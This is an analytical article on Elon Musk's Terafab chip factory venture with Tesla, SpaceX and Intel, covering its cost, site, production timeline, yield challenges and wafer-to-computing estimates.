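Musk began publicly expressing concern about chips soon after Davos. On an earnings call, probably Tesla's in late January, he asked about chip factories, "Can someone else build these things?" (TechYes). On March 21, at a disused power plant in Austin, he announced that his own companies would build them. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying, "We either build the Terafab or we don't have the chips."

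Built In's *What Is Elon Musk's Terafab Project?* reports Musk's estimate that the industry was making 20 GW of AI chips a year, 2% of the terawatt (1,000 GW) he expected SpaceX, xAI and Tesla to use annually. The 20 GW figure is plausible, since the chips sold in 2026 come to about 18 GW, including their share of server power. The terawatt figure is Musk's forecast of his own companies' demand, which nobody can check.

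By August Tesla had made a stronger claim, writing that it and SpaceX would need "far more chips than current & future global production can supply", according to Electrek's *Tesla, SpaceX confirm 'Terafab' chip fab site* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Occasion | Limit named |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | Davos | Electricity |
| Late January (probably) | Tesla earnings call | Chip factories |
| March 21 | Terafab announcement | Chips, and power on the ground |
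| June | SpaceX prospectus | Chips, data centers and power |
| August 4 | SpaceX earnings call | Memory |
| August 6 | Terafab site announcement | Chips |
| October 20 | SpaceX earnings call | Chips, by implication: 20 GW of new power planned for 10 GW of new computing |

### How power could come first and chips second

Musk connected the power and chip limits in March. He expected to use 100 to 200 GW of new chips a year on Earth and about a terawatt in space, "Just because of power constraints on the ground", as 3DTested quotes him. Companies can add only so much power on the ground each year, but every satellite generates its own, so once rockets can launch enough satellites, the supply of chips becomes the limit.

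SpaceX's targets for orbit allow a rough test. The table starts from Musk's 20 GW in 2026 and assumes that chip output keeps growing 1.88-fold a year, the rate estimated earlier.

| Year | World output of AI chips | SpaceX's target for orbit | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 38 GW | 1 GW | 3% |
| 2028 | 71 GW | 10 GW | 14% |
| 2029 | 133 GW | 100 GW | 75% |

On this schedule, chips would become the limit in 2029, just after Terafab is due to start volume production. But meeting the 2029 target would require about 10,000 Starship flights in one year. If launches fall behind, rockets rather than chips will limit orbital AI.

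The chip shortage also doesn't depend on moving computing to orbit. SpaceX plans to have more power than chips in 2027, when almost all of its computing will still be on the ground. Musk puts the limit on the ground at 100 to 200 GW of his chips a year, which is five to ten times what the whole industry made in 2026. That is hard to reconcile with his warning at Davos that chip production would exceed the available power within months.

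His position makes more sense for products other than data centers. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Terafab would at first make one kind of chip for Tesla's cars and its Optimus humanoid robots and another, called D3, for satellites. A robot can charge from an ordinary socket and a satellite makes its own electricity, so neither has to wait for a large grid connection, but a shortage of chips would hold back both.

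### Partners, site and cost

Terafab is a joint venture between Tesla and SpaceX, and Intel is to provide the manufacturing process. Tesla is building a research plant beside its Austin car factory for roughly $3 billion. The research plant will make only a few thousand wafers a month, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla to Spend $3 Billion on Chip Fab, Taps Intel for Support* (2026). SpaceX is responsible for the main plant in Grimes County, about an hour northwest of Houston. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* gives its size as 100 million square feet, or 3.6 square miles, nine times the size of Gigasat.

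The announced cost has varied a lot. Manufacturing Dive (2026) reported that a public notice in May put it at $55 billion for the initial plant and up to $119 billion with later phases. In August the companies put the first phase at $16.8 billion. They may have shrunk the project or just divided it into more phases.

In March, Musk planned to make 2-nanometer chips, the most advanced then in production. By April he had chosen Intel's 14A, a newer process that Intel was still developing. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, confirmed in October that Terafab would license 14A and that Musk's team would build and run the plant, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026). Terafab was also talking to TSMC, which would not license its technology but might help build and maintain the plant in return for space there. Musk rejected rumors of a TSMC takeover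 and suggested a clean-room "sublease" instead, according to Shilov's *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab* (2026). A sublease could suit TSMC, which was short of clean rooms.

SpaceX has reasons to start quickly regardless of chip supply. The 35% federal credit with the end-of-2026 deadline, which Tesla also wants for its solar plant, could be worth up to $5.9 billion on a $16.8 billion first phase. Musk also said he wanted existing suppliers to expand, and announcing a rival factory may encourage them to do so.

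### Why a leading chip factory takes years

Musk told investors in October that volume production might start in the third or fourth quarter of 2028, with "big error bars". *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says* (Cherney, 2026) reports that he called the dates "very aggressive" and notes that advanced American factories can take three years or more to build.

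The building is the easier part of a chip factory, but it still needs clean rooms. Their floors must barely vibrate, and filters must remove almost all dust because a particle too small to see can ruin a circuit. The factory also needs extremely pure water and gases at every machine.

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. These machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin, which give off EUV light, and mirrors use that light to project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. Terafab should get its first EUV machine in mid-2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027*, but the machine may sit idle until the research plant is ready. In October, an analyst asked Musk whether SpaceX had ordered any. He did not answer directly, but he thanked ASML and other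 suppliers for speeding up deliveries.

The slowest job is raising the yield, the share of chips that work. A wafer goes through roughly a thousand steps. If each step succeeded 99.9% of the time, only 37% of chips would work; at 99.99%, about 90% would. Engineers find and fix faults by making wafers, testing them and adjusting the machines, but each wafer takes about three months to finish. Terafab's first test chip, due in May or June 2027, will contain SRAM, a type of memory whose regular grid of cells makes faults easy to locate. From then until the third quarter of 2028, engineers would have time for only about five full rounds of this process in sequence, although they can run several experiments at once.

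Starting a chip factory also takes experience. TSMC sent staff from Taiwan to help start its first Arizona factory and still needed about three and a half years, from April 2021 to late 2024, to reach volume production with a process it already ran at home. Terafab would have about two years from its site announcement to do so with Intel's 14A process, which no company has yet run at high volume. Intel expects to begin its own high-volume ramp in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*), so Terafab would have to reach that stage within about a quarter of the company that invented the process.

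### From wafers to a terawatt

The venture has told equipment makers that it wants to produce 1 million wafers a month after 2032, about 700,000 of them for memory and the rest for logic (processors), according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. Nvidia's Rubin chip gives an idea of how much computing that would be. Each Rubin has two very large pieces of silicon, or dies, and a wafer has room for about 60. Suppose 80% of the chips work and each needs 2.5 kilowatts with its supporting equipment:

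- chips per wafer: 60 ÷ 2 × 80% = 24
- computing per wafer: 24 × 2.5 kW = 60 kW
- output from 300,000 logic wafers a month: 3.6 million a year × 60 kW = 216 GW
- logic wafers needed for a terawatt: 1,000 GW ÷ 60 kW = 16.7 million a year

So the reported target would supply about a fifth of the terawatt, which is still eleven times Musk's figure for the whole industry in 2026. Reaching the terawatt would take about as many wafers as all of TSMC's factories can process, roughly 17 million a year, and most of TSMC's wafers are for older, simpler chips. Future chips will probably use more power per unit of area, so the number of wafers needed could be much lower.

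The budget is also too small for a terawatt of computing a year. A commonly quoted industry estimate for a 2-nanometer factory is $28 billion for 50,000 wafers a month. At that price, factories to make the logic chips for a terawatt would cost about $780 billion, over six times the $119 billion in the public notice. If SpaceX spent all of the $16.8 billion first phase on logic, it would pay for capacity of about 30,000 wafers a month, or 22 GW of computing a year, which would be a very large addition to today's world supply.

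Terafab could run short of memory even though its planned 700,000 memory wafers a month would rival Samsung's estimated capacity. Each Rubin carries 96 memory dies, in eight stacks of twelve, which take up roughly a fifth of a wafer. The 24 Rubins from one logic wafer would need nearly five memory wafers, even with no manufacturing losses, but Terafab plans to make only a little over two for each logic wafer. It would have to buy the rest or make chips that use less memory, such as those for cars and robots.

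Terafab also needs a separate manufacturing process for memory, because 14A is for logic. Intel may be involved in memory too. *Terafab and DRAM reveal Tan's long-term vision for Intel* (Liang, 2026) treats Terafab and memory as parts of the same strategy. Musk intends to keep buying from Samsung and Micron until the plant is running.

### What chip analysts think

Jon Peddie Research, which follows the graphics-chip industry, thinks the economics look sound on paper, given tax breaks, Intel's process and a company that makes the chips it uses. SoftwareSeni adds that Tesla and SpaceX would be guaranteed customers for Terafab, an advantage most new chip factories lack. It also supports the decision to make more than processors. In 2025, the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic production,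 so a factory that made only processors would not have helped them much.

The doubts are mainly about execution. Analysts cited in TechSoda's *Terafab Partnership* call advanced chipmaking "brutally difficult" and question whether it suits a company used to moving like a startup. They also ask whether Intel can support Terafab while maintaining its own production. One contributor to the industry forum SemiWiki expected production in 2030 at the earliest, because the site was still awaiting approval in May. Anonymous forum posts are weak evidence, but 2030 is more realistic than 2028 because it would give Terafab about as long as TSMC needed in Arizona.

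Jon Peddie Research saw the best opening in chips that can withstand radiation and heat in orbit, a market it considers neglected. That was a reasonable argument in the spring, but Nvidia has since announced Kyber Galaxy, its computer for satellites, and SpaceX has chosen Nvidia's chips for Starmind.

### Why SpaceX is buying only Nvidia systems

On August 4, two days before the companies announced Terafab's site, Musk said SpaceX had "decided to build exclusively on NVIDIA" for its new computing capacity. According to the SpaceX transcript, he considered Nvidia's Vera Rubin the best design available.

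SpaceX's commitment to Nvidia doesn't conflict with Terafab for the next two years, because Terafab won't have chips to sell until late 2028 at the earliest. SpaceX wants another 10 GW of computing in 2027 and can get it only from an existing supplier. The commitment may also help it secure a larger allocation while chips are scarce. Tesla can still use Terafab's chips in cars and robots.

In March, Musk wanted Terafab to make D3 chips for satellites, but the first Starmind satellites will carry Nvidia chips. SpaceX could switch to D3 once Terafab is running. If it stays with Nvidia, Terafab will lose the market that was supposed to take most of its terawatt of chips, unless Nvidia has its own chips made there.

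SpaceX plans to spend far less on Terafab than on Nvidia's products. By the Cape Fear Advisors estimate, the 2027 computing expansion would cost more than thirteen times as much as Terafab's first phase. When an analyst asked on the August call about the capital needed for projects such as Terafab, finance chief Bret Johnsen discussed investment in general and gave no figure for the factory.
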